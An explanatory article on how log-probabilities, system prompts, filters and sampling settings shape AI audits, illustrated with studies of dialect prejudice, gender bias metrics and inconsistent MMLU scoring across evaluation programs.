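# Log-probability access and the layers around a language model in AI audits

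## From logits to the answer an auditor sees

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To produce an answer, the software around the model uses those probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Chatbots, coding assistants and many search tools work this way. Regulators, researchers and developers audit these products by running structured tests for biased answers, dangerous abilities or unannounced changes.

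Most auditors never see the probabilities. They send a question through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another, and get text back. Several other pieces of software sit between the auditor and the model, and each one that changes the input or the output is a layer. RUSI (2026), a London security think tank, distinguishes the model from the system, which is the model built into an application with a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. An auditor using a chat window tests the system, and whether the result also holds for the model depends on what the layers did.

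In a hypothetical audit, an auditor wants to know whether a bank's lending chatbot treats applicants alike. The auditor pastes in an applicant's details and adds, "Should the bank approve this loan? Answer yes or no."

### Before the model runs

The question may first go through an input filter, a separate classifier that scores the text for forbidden content. If the filter blocks the question, the model never runs, so there are no probabilities for that question. The refusal the auditor sees comes from outside the model.

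If the question passes, the product adds text, mainly a system prompt. This is a block of instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's words and that the user usually cannot see. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's APIs, calls the current version a developer message and describes it as instructions that the model should follow "regardless of messages sent by the user". The bank might use it to tell the model to be cautious with self-employed applicants. An auditor who did not know about that instruction could easily mistake its effect for a bias in the model.

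The same model can also receive different instructions in an app than through an API. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and updates to that prompt do not apply to the API. An auditor who tests through the API and then writes about the app has therefore tested a different input from the one the model receives in the app. For its current models, Anthropic publishes only the version of the core prompt used in some chats with web search turned off. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, praises the company for also publishing old versions, but notes that it does not do the same for Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

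A chat template then joins the pieces into one string, with markers that show where the operator's text ends, where the user's begins and where the model's reply should start. The tokenizer cuts the string into tokens and replaces each with a number. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which may become "com", "put" and "ation". The auditor's short question may come after several thousand tokens that the auditor did not write, and every probability the model then computes is conditional on all of them.

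### Logits, softmax and temperature

The model's output at each step is a list of raw scores, one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. For a token *i* with logit *z*, at a temperature *T*, it reads:

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A three-token vocabulary is enough to show the arithmetic, although real vocabularies often hold more than 100,000 tokens. Suppose "Yes" has a logit of 2, "No" a logit of 1 and "Perhaps" a logit of 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

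| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 | Log-probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 | −0.408 |
| No | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 | −1.408 |
| Perhaps | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 | −2.408 |

Temperature is a setting in the serving software and does not change the trained model. Low values shift probability towards the most likely token, and high values spread it more evenly across tokens. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest logit instead, which is called greedy decoding.

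The last column holds the log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and less likely tokens have more negative values. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines them at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the user has chosen for the text. The gaps between log-probabilities equal the gaps between logits, so "Yes" leads "No" by exactly 1 in both columns. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would have produced the same probabilities and log-probabilities.

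### Picking a token, then the next

vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, documents how it gets from logits to a token. It first masks forbidden tokens by overwriting their logits with minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of exactly zero. The operator may have banned certain words, or allowed only "Yes" and "No". Next the software can add a fixed bias to the logits of chosen tokens, and it can apply penalties that make tokens from the earlier text less likely to recur. If the temperature is practically zero, vLLM picks the highest logit that remains. Otherwise it divides the logits by the temperature, trims the list of candidates and draws one at random.

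Three trimming methods are common. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With the three-token vocabulary, a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, "Yes" and "No" add up to 0.910, so "Perhaps" is dropped and the other two rise to 0.731 and 0.269. An auditor could then ask the question ten thousand times and never see "Perhaps", even though the model gives it a probability of 9%.

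The draw is where most of the information disappears. The text records that "Yes" won, and nothing about the margin.

Longer answers repeat the whole cycle, with each new token joining the input for the next step. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product of conditional probabilities, and its log-probability is a sum:

$$\log P(t_1,\dots,t_n\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

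Here *x* is the full input, including hidden instructions, and the *t*s are the answer's tokens. If the three tokens of "computation" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the word has a probability of 0.36. Their natural logarithms, −0.693, −0.223 and −0.105, add up to −1.022. No term in such a sum can be positive, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones just because they are longer. Auditors who compare answers of unequal length sometimes divide the sum by the number of tokens, which can change which answer scores higher.

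### After the model has answered

An output filter may check all or part of the reply and replace it with a stock message. The log-probabilities of the model's tokens then apply to the withheld reply, not to the message the auditor sees.

Even without a filter, some program has to turn the reply into something to display. OpenAI's format has separate fields for ordinary text, refusals and tool calls, which are requests the model writes for another program to carry out. An interface that prints only the text field can show a refusal as a blank. The bank's app might display a green tick whenever it finds the word "yes" in the reply, which would hide the condition in "Yes, if the applicant's income can be verified".

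### Why probabilities are finer than text

Suppose the auditor sends the loan question twice, changing only the applicant's name. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.62 with the first name and 0.55 with the second. Greedy decoding outputs "Yes" both times, so the auditor records no difference.

Random sampling does let the gap through, slowly. Each reply is then a weighted coin toss with variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the auditor has to collect enough tosses to tell two coins apart. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models, and it carries over to two prompts. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the gap, it comes to:

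$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.62\times0.38+0.55\times0.45)}{0.07^2}\approx 770$$

That is about 770 replies for each prompt, or more than 1,500 in all. After 100 replies each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, as large as the gap itself. The cost rises with the inverse square of the gap, so telling 0.56 from 0.55 would take roughly 39,000 replies per prompt. With exact log-probabilities, one query for each name returns −0.478 and −0.598, and the auditor has the answer. (On hosted models the figures fluctuate a little between identical requests, as Chauvin and colleagues found.)

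Two queries can establish a difference between two prompts, but to establish a bias the auditor needs many applicants and many names. Exact probabilities help less there, because they remove only part of the noise. Miller splits the variance of a test score into the variation between questions and the randomness of the answers to each question. In an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first part is 1/12 and the second is 1/6. Reading probabilities instead of single sampled answers eliminates the second part, which is two-thirds of the total. The rest shrinks only if the auditor adds questions. Miller also works through a comparison of two models on 198 questions, under similar assumptions. The smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 13.2 percentage points with one sampled answer per question and 7.5 with ten. Exact probabilities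 would lower it to about 6.6 by the same formula, so ten samples capture most of the benefit.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, because doing so rounds every probability to 0 or 1. In the evenly spread example, this triples the variation between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also shift the average score. If the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from one-third to 1, the true mean score is 0.67, but the mean score at temperature zero is 0.75. In the loan question, the same rounding turns both 0.62 and 0.55 into 1.

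A more serious limit applies to reasoning models, which include many of the newest models. They write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so the log-probability of "Yes" at the end is conditional on the chain that the software sampled. The model may assign a 99% probability to "Yes" after one chain and to "No" after another. The overall probability is an average over all possible chains, so the auditor must again collect samples to estimate it. Miller therefore restricts the method to tests that the model answers without such reasoning.

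### Four kinds of access to probabilities

Full logits give an auditor the most information. With the whole list, the auditor can recompute the probabilities at any temperature and add up those of every token that means yes ("Yes", "yes", the same word with a space in front). Hosted models rarely provide full logits, but someone who runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can get them by changing the settings. An answer on vLLM's forum, *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, gives the program's default limit as 20 log-probabilities per token. The operator can raise the limit to the size of the vocabulary, but this slows the program considerably.

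Most APIs that return log-probabilities return them only for the k most likely tokens. (This k is unrelated to the top-k setting that trims candidates before the draw.) Chauvin and colleagues tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, where an endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Of the endpoints they could reach, 23% returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens. If "No" is missing from such a list, the auditor knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the last token listed. Top-k log-probabilities are therefore good enough for comparing "Yes" and "No" when the two are close competitors, but little use for studying an answer that the model gives once in a million tries.

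In prompt scoring, the auditor supplies both the question and a candidate answer, and the software returns the log-probability of each supplied token, however improbable. The auditor can therefore score an unlikely answer without waiting for the model to produce it by chance. vLLM also supports this, under the name "prompt logprobs".

With text only, the auditor counts answers, at the prices worked out above.

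Which of the four an auditor gets can depend on the interface as much as on the model. In the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, the user Jiri_Podivin described asking Gemini 2.0 Flash for log-probabilities through an interface that imitates OpenAI's request format. The server rejected the request because it did not recognize the field, and someone replied that the interface did not support the feature yet. OpenAI's own support was inconsistent in 2026. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got log-probabilities from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, but on some of these models, requesting two or more alternatives per token caused a server error. One user reported that for other models in the GPT-5 series, the API returned the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

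### Raw and processed values

A returned log-probability can be taken before or after the sampling procedure adjusts the model's scores, and vLLM offers both. It records raw values before applying any masks, penalties or temperature, and processed values after applying all of these and the trimming. The operator chooses one of four modes, since either kind can be returned as logits or log-probabilities.

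In the three-token example, with a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.9, the raw log-probability of "Yes" is still −0.408, a probability of 0.665. The processed log-probability is −0.127, a probability of 0.881, because the lower temperature favours the most likely token and the top-p cutoff removes "Perhaps". The raw figure is the right one for comparing models, while the processed figure shows how often users will read "Yes". An auditor who mistakes one for the other will report a difference that comes entirely from the settings.

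vLLM's older engine returned processed log-probabilities, while its successor, V1, returns raw ones by default. A host that upgraded between two audits could therefore return different numbers for the same model and prompt.

Raw values in this sense are taken before sampling, but they still depend on the system prompt. The bank's line about self-employed applicants is part of the input, so it affects the raw values as much as the processed ones.

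### Black-, grey- and white-box access

Auditors usually describe their access with three terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities used in sampling. White-box access covers the full system, including the weights (the trained parameters), the activations (the intermediate values computed for a given input) and the ability to train the model further. The paper also defines outside-the-box access, which covers background information such as documentation, training data and deployment details. A copy of the system prompt would count as this kind of access.

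*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations, but whether it is enough for a serious audit is disputed. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with only black-box access cannot study the input and output filters separately from the rest of the system.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort particular permissions into the three classes. The ones that bear on probabilities and filters are these:

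| Class of access | Outputs and probabilities | Filters |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Text, in some cases with the model's written reasoning | Switching input and output classifiers on or off |
| Grey-box | Log-probabilities, logits, choice of sampling method | Seeing how the classifiers respond |
| White-box | Logits, activations and gradients, to view and to change | Inspecting and testing the classifiers apart from the model |

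Researchers don't agree on the boundaries between access categories. For instance, Charnock and colleagues count further training on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box or near-white-box access.

Switching off a filter removes a layer, but the evaluator still has only black-box access, as the top right cell of the table shows, because they still see only text. The three terms describe how far into the model an auditor can see, not which layers were running. An auditor may have log-probabilities, which count as grey-box access, for a model behind a system prompt they have never read, or may have only text from a model with every filter off. Outsiders often cannot find out which layers were in place. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) concluded that most developers were not open enough about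 which version of a model they were serving, or about the components and filters they had added to it.

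## Dialect prejudice measured in word probabilities

In the loan example, changing the name shifted the probability of "Yes" without changing the answer. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues looked for similar shifts when the dialect changed. They compared what language models predict about people who write in African American English (AAE), a dialect that linguists associate with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and people who write in Standard American English (SAE). The prompts never mention race.

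### Matched guise probing

Matched guise probing adapts an experiment that sociolinguists have used since about 1960. In a matched guise study, people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' characters. The probing method gives a model written texts instead of recordings.

One pair of texts begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says [text] tends to be" and recorded the probability of "lazy", "intelligent" and other adjectives as the next token. They repeated this with several prompts because small changes of wording can have unpredictable effects on a model. The preprint of their study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, lists nine prompts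 for the adjectives.

The main data were 2,019 AAE tweets paired with SAE translations, which isolate the effect of dialect because the meaning stays the same. The study also used 2,000 unpaired tweets from the two dialects. The unpaired tweets also differ in topic, as posts by two real job applicants would.

The adjectives come from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies (1933, 1951 and 1969) in which Americans picked from a list the five words that best described an ethnic group. Another study followed in 2012. Of the 84 adjectives on the list, the researchers could use only the 37 that were single tokens in every model's vocabulary. The same rule excluded multi-word job names, such as "coal miner".

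### The association score

For paired texts, the score of a word *x* is the average log ratio of its probabilities under the two guises:

$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid \text{AAE text }i)}{P(x\mid \text{SAE text }i)}$$

A positive score means that the model associates the word more strongly with AAE, and a negative score that it associates the word more strongly with SAE. Here is an invented example with three pairs of tweets and the word "lazy":

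| Pair | Probability after AAE | Probability after SAE | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 2.00 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 1.25 | 0.223 |

The average is 0.305. Since *e* to the power of 0.305 is 1.36, "lazy" is typically about 36% more probable after the AAE version. For unpaired texts, the researchers add up the probabilities within each dialect, then take the log of the ratio. With the same numbers, that gives log(0.020/0.015), or 0.288.

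The ratio corrects for words that are common in any context, because a word's general frequency affects both guises equally. But it also discards the word's absolute probability. A rise from 0.0002 to 0.0004 gets the same score as a rise from 0.2 to 0.4, although users would almost never see the first word and would often see the second.

### Overt and covert stereotypes

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, all now old: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For comparison, they also used prompts that named race, such as "The black person is", and scored the adjectives against the same prompts with "white" in place of "black".

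| Source | Five adjectives most strongly associated with African Americans or AAE |
|---|---|
| People, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, race named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, dialect only | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

GPT-3.5 showed the same split, with five positive adjectives when the prompt mentioned race and five negative ones when it contained only dialect. The researchers also measured how highly each model ranked the adjectives people had chosen, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random rankings average 0.162. GPT-3.5's dialect associations scored 0.466 against the 1933 study and 0.230 against the 2012 one.

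The article describes the covert stereotypes as more negative than any that experimenters have recorded in people. This comparison is looser than it sounds, because the people in the Princeton studies chose words that described a group, whereas the models' scores rank words by the difference between two groups. A word can therefore rank highest in the models' scores without being a likely description of either group.

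To study the effect of human feedback training, the team compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model without such training. They measured stereotype strength, the average association score of the 1933 stereotypes minus that of the other adjectives. When the prompts named race, stereotype strength fell from 0.135 in GPT-3 to −0.119 in GPT-3.5. When the prompts varied only dialect, it went from 0.153 to 0.187, a change that was not statistically significant. A strength of 0.187 means that AAE raised the probabilities of the stereotypical adjectives about 21% more than those of the others. Feedback training therefore widened the gap between overt and covert bias by reducing overt bias, and there is no clear evidence that it increased covert bias.

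The researchers also report that larger models had stronger covert stereotypes. In T5, the strength rose from 0.005 in the smallest version to 0.113 in the largest, but in GPT-2 it barely changed, from 0.087 to 0.089.

### Jobs and verdicts

When the same method was applied to 84 occupations instead of the adjectives, the models associated AAE with less prestigious jobs. The jobs most associated with AAE included cook, soldier and guard, and the least associated included psychologist, professor and economist. Across the models, the association scores accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige. For GPT-3.5 alone, the figure was 2% and not statistically significant, partly because it linked AAE with music and entertainment.

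For the verdicts, the prompt stated that someone was accused of a crime, quoted a tweet as the person's statement and ended with "He should be". The researchers compared the probabilities of "acquitted" and "convicted". For a second prompt, which described a first-degree murderer, they compared "life" and "death".

| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death sentence, AAE | Death sentence, SAE |
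|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

Every difference except T5's is statistically significant. T5 has no conviction figures because the two words are not single tokens in its vocabulary. Some individual versions showed the opposite difference. For example, the smaller RoBERTa chose death for 24.6% of the AAE texts and 28.8% of the SAE texts.

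These percentages come from word probabilities, not from verdicts the models wrote. The researchers divided the probabilities of "life" and "death" with the tweet by their probabilities in the same prompt without it, and counted whichever word had the higher result. Suppose "life" has a probability of 0.80 without a tweet and 0.72 with one, while "death" goes from 0.10 to 0.095. The results are 0.90 and 0.95, so this counts as a death sentence, even though the model is still more than seven times as likely to write "life". The correction is reasonable for comparing dialects because it applies equally to both, but it means that 10.5% is not the rate at which GPT-4 would have sentenced AAE speakers to death in writing.

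Hofmann and colleagues decided against sampling written verdicts because RoBERTa is not suited to generating text and some of the other models would have needed jailbreaking (using prompts that get around a model's refusals), which can distort the answers. Sampling would also have added written justifications, but these are often a poor guide to what a model does.

### Working with five probabilities

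For GPT-4, OpenAI's API returned only the five most likely tokens, and the adjectives would often have been missing. The researchers used logit bias to restrict GPT-4's next token to the 37 adjectives, read the top five probabilities, and divided the remaining probability equally among the other 32. If the top five added up to 0.90, each of the others would get 0.10/32, or about 0.003.

This is good enough to identify the top adjectives, whose real probabilities are available, but not to rank the rest. Hofmann and colleagues explain that they had to leave GPT-4 out of the comparison with the human studies, the analysis of job prestige and every measurement of how well a model predicts AAE text. The workaround also excludes all other tokens, which makes each probability a share among the 37 adjectives, so one cannot tell from the scores whether AAE made all 37 more likely. For the verdicts,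 logit bias kept both outcomes in the top five, so no guessing was necessary.

### Dialect or unfamiliar text

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 react badly to any unusual English. Using stories translated into several dialects, they measured a stereotype strength of 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English. The Indian English result was not significantly different from zero.

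The researchers also added noise to the SAE tweets by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing letters and words. The models found this noisy text much harder to predict than AAE, but its stereotype strength was 0.048, against 0.097 for AAE. Real features of AAE produced stereotypes, most strongly the use of "be" for habitual actions, as in "she be drinking", while an invented error, "he am going", produced none.

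Unfamiliarity alone therefore cannot explain the results. Still, the noisy text produced about half the effect of AAE, a large effect for a control. The paper's explanation is that random noise sometimes reproduces real features of the dialect, such as dropping "is" or using "-in" instead of "-ing".

How stable the scores are depends on the model. Across prompts, the adjective scores had correlations above 0.70 for GPT-2 and RoBERTa and above 0.85 for T5, but only above 0.50 for GPT-3.5. Between the paired and unpaired tweets, GPT-3.5's correlation was just 0.19 and not significant. The researchers attribute this to high scores for words like "musical" and "artistic" that appeared only in the paired set. An auditor with just one of the two sets would have listed different stereotypes for GPT-3.5.

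### What newer models show

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested later models, including GPT-5.5 and versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, on 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, planning and programming. Each problem appeared in both SAE and African American Vernacular English, Yang's term for the dialect. All eight models scored 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points lower overall on the dialect versions, both with and without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 91.1% on the SAE versions and 88.0% on the dialect versions.

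Yang also measured how well nine open-weight base models predicted the text of the problems. The average log-probability per token was about 0.56 lower for the dialect versions, so a typical token got a little over half the probability it would have had in SAE. Later training does not reliably correct this imbalance. Reward models, which score answers during training, favoured SAE on programming problems and the dialect on logic and planning.

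Newer models still handle the two dialects differently, but Yang did not repeat the tests of adjectives, jobs or verdicts, so those results don't show whether the models still associate AAE with "lazy" or "aggressive". A model can be worse at solving problems in a dialect without associating its speakers with negative traits, and the reverse is also possible. Anyone repeating those tests on open-weight models would need the noisy-text control again, because AAE is still harder for them to predict. On closed models, the first obstacle would be getting probabilities at all.

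### Whether the scores predict text or decisions

Critics of token-probability metrics object that nobody uses a language model by reading the probability of "lazy". The verdict experiment does not resolve this objection, because its decisions also came from probabilities. A direct test would score a set of models on these metrics and then count the biased decisions the same models make in real use. Three studies from 2025 do not run this test, but two of them compare token probabilities with something closer to ordinary use.

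In *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) tested the same stereotypes in two ways. They started from WinoQueer, a set of sentence pairs about harmful claims that LGBTQ+ people had reported in a survey. The token-probability score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence a higher probability than its counterpart about a majority group. A score of 50 means no overall bias.

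The second test used textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For example, the model must judge whether "James is a danger to children" follows from "James is queer". The right answer is always that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. The main score is the percentage of cases in which the model rates the second sentence as more likely to follow when the first names the minority group than when it names the majority group.

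The researchers ran both tests on nine versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They tested each as released and after two kinds of debiasing, which consisted of further training on news about the LGBTQ+ community or on its members' tweets. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Version | Token-probability score | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base Uncased | As released | 74.5 | 62.5 |
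| BERT Base Uncased | Trained on tweets | 41.1 | 51.4 |
| BERT Large Cased | As released | 70.7 | 63.2 |
| BERT Large Cased | Trained on news | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | As released | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Trained on tweets | 38.7 | 72.4 |

Both scores fell for the first model. For the other two, the token-probability score fell while the entailment score rose, so an auditor who relied on token probabilities would have passed models that had become worse on the entailment test. The researchers tried eight ways of turning entailment results into a bias score. The one that best matched the token-probability score had an R² of 0.328, so it accounted for less than a third of the variation in that score.

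This is strong evidence that the two methods are not interchangeable, but it does not show that token probabilities are the faulty one. The eight entailment scores also disagreed with each other, with an R² above 0.5 for only 5 of the 28 pairs. The models needed extra training to do the entailment task, and that training may have changed the biases under study. The models are also small by current standards, with at most 1.6 billion parameters. Felkner and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better and recommend using both, along with tests of the finished application.

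Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, compared token probabilities with the words that models produce. They gave six open-weight models descriptions such as a person with a moustache or long hair, and measured the balance between "he", "she" and "they". Some prompts mentioned gender and some did not, and some contained an explicit instruction. For each prompt, the researchers recorded each pronoun's probability as the first token and generated ten replies.

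Wording strongly affected most models' pronoun probabilities, which shifted by about 0.5 on average between versions of a prompt, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). Prompts that looked more like a bias test produced more "they" and less "he". When the researchers made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published bias tests, the measured bias changed significantly and in some cases reversed.

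The generated replies exaggerated these shifts. Suppose a change of prompt moves "he" from 0.45 to 0.40 and "they" from 0.40 to 0.45. The probabilities shift by only 0.05, but a model that always writes its most likely pronoun switches from "he" every time to "they" every time. Probabilities are therefore the steadier measure for comparing models or prompts. But Gao and Kreiss point out that they may understate what users experience, because users see the switch. The first token also doesn't always match the answer a model goes on to write.

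These findings partly support matched guise probing. If mentioning gender makes a model's answers look fairer, a test that never names the group should be harder to game. The findings also suggest that the contrast between overt and covert stereotypes may come partly from the wording of the prompts, since only the overt prompts name race.

Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, used conditional probabilities to audit 16 open models with up to 70.6 billion parameters. They measured, for example, how likely "a man" or "nonbinary" was after "The person who has testosterone is". For words of several tokens, they summed the tokens' log-probabilities, which avoids the single-token limit of the dialect study. Summing also puts long words at a disadvantage, so they included 47 unrelated nouns, such as "windscreen", for comparison. In the largest T5 model, every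 gender term except "a man" and "a woman" was less likely than the typical unrelated noun.

Larger models linked sex characteristics more closely with the conventional gender, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between model size and the strength of the link. The index used to measure this link compares different words in the same context, so word length and rarity can affect it. A second set of tests used the matched guise design to compare the same word in two contexts, which removes the effect of length. For example, compared with the same sentence about a man, "The person who is transgender has" tended to raise the models' probabilities for mental illnesses more than for physical ones.

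The paper warns that such associations could lead to misdiagnosis, but it did not test any diagnoses. Its better argument for reading probabilities is that an auditor who reads a few hundred replies could easily miss completions that some users will see. At a low temperature, a single user will usually see only the most likely completion, but when millions of people use a model at higher temperatures, some of them will also see less likely ones.

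## Multiple-choice answers read from the first token

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, noticed that the LLaMA models scored far lower there than in the paper that introduced them. The test was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation software. Three programs for running MMLU were in circulation, and they gave different scores to the same models on the same questions:

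| Model | Original code | Stanford's HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The harness, which the leaderboard used, put Falcon-40B ahead of LLaMA-65B. The other two programs put LLaMA-65B ahead by 7 or 8 points.

The prompts differed slightly. The original code and HELM began with a line naming the subject, while the harness left that line out and put the word "Choices:" above the options. The scoring rules differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters and took the highest. HELM checked whether the model's most likely token, of all tokens, was the correct letter. If a model's most likely token was "Zygote", it could still get the point under the original code but not under HELM. The harness added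 up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each complete answer, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch", and compared the totals.

LLaMA-65B's scores under the original code and HELM are only 0.1 points apart, so ignoring every token except the four letters made almost no difference for that model. All three programs put five solved examples in the prompt, which makes a stray token such as "Zygote" less likely. Scoring complete answers is therefore the most likely cause of the 15-point drop. But Hugging Face did not vary the prompts and the scoring rules separately, and users also found a fault in how the harness split prompts and answers into tokens, which hurt the LLaMA models in particular. Contributors to the harness then rewrote its MMLU test to match the original. A year later, scores that could not be compared were still common enough that Stanford set up a separate leaderboard. Stanford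 CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes this leaderboard, which uses standardised prompts and shows every raw prompt and prediction.

### Letters or full answers

Evaluators mostly use one of two formats. In option-letter scoring, the prompt lists the options and the evaluator compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. In full-text scoring, also called cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator uses prompt scoring to get the log-probability of each answer in turn. The model never sees the alternatives, so their order cannot affect the result. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) also describes a hybrid, which lists the options without letters and scores their full texts.

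An invented question shows why the formats can disagree: "Where in a kitchen should fresh milk go?" The options are "refrigerator", "freezer" and "cupboard under the sink". Suppose that, after the question alone, the model gives "fridge" a probability of 0.50. "Fridge" is not an option, so the evaluator scores only these:

| Answer | Tokens | Probability | Log-probability | Per token | Per character |
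|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refrigerator | 2 | 0.152 | −1.884 | −0.942 | −0.157 |
| freezer | 1 | 0.200 | −1.609 | −1.609 | −0.230 |
| cupboard under the sink | 5 | 0.006 | −5.116 | −1.023 | −0.222 |

Scored by plain probability, the model's answer is "freezer", which is wrong, even though the model gives the two words for the right place a combined probability of 0.652. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem, in which different wordings of one answer split its probability and the evaluator counts only the wording on the list.

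Their remedy is to compare each answer's probability with its probability in the same kind of task before the model has seen the question. This is a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{score}(a)=\log P(a\mid \text{question})-\log P(a\mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

If "refrigerator" has a probability of 0.0001 after a neutral prompt and "freezer" has 0.0002, the question makes "refrigerator" 1,520 times more likely and "freezer" 1,000 times more likely, so "refrigerator" scores higher. The correction works here because some of the probability that would go to "refrigerator" also goes to "fridge" after the neutral prompt.

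Competition between wordings cannot change the prediction if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, a 2023 reply to the idea, points out. In the milk example, 0.642 lies outside the options and the gap is 0.048, so competition could change the prediction. With option letters, the same model might give "A" 0.55, "B" 0.35 and "C" 0.02. That leaves 0.08 outside the options, which is less than the gap of 0.20, so competition could not change the prediction.

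Answer length is a separate problem. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens corrects the penalty on "refrigerator", but it also ranks "cupboard under the sink" above "freezer", even though "freezer" is 33 times more probable. Words like "the" are easy to predict once the phrase has begun, so they raise its average. Dividing by the number of characters gives the same ranking here and does not depend on how the tokenizer splits words.

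How a tokenizer splits a word also affects the word's probability. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, compared strings that had just made it into a tokenizer's vocabulary with similar strings that had just missed it. In models with 850 million parameters, being a single token raised a string's log-probability by about 1 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. In small models, the factor was as high as 17. Multiplying the probability of "refrigerator" by 2.7 would raise it from 0.152 to 0.41, enough to put it ahead of "freezer" without correcting for length. But these effects are averages over many strings, so an evaluator cannot use them to correct the score of one word.

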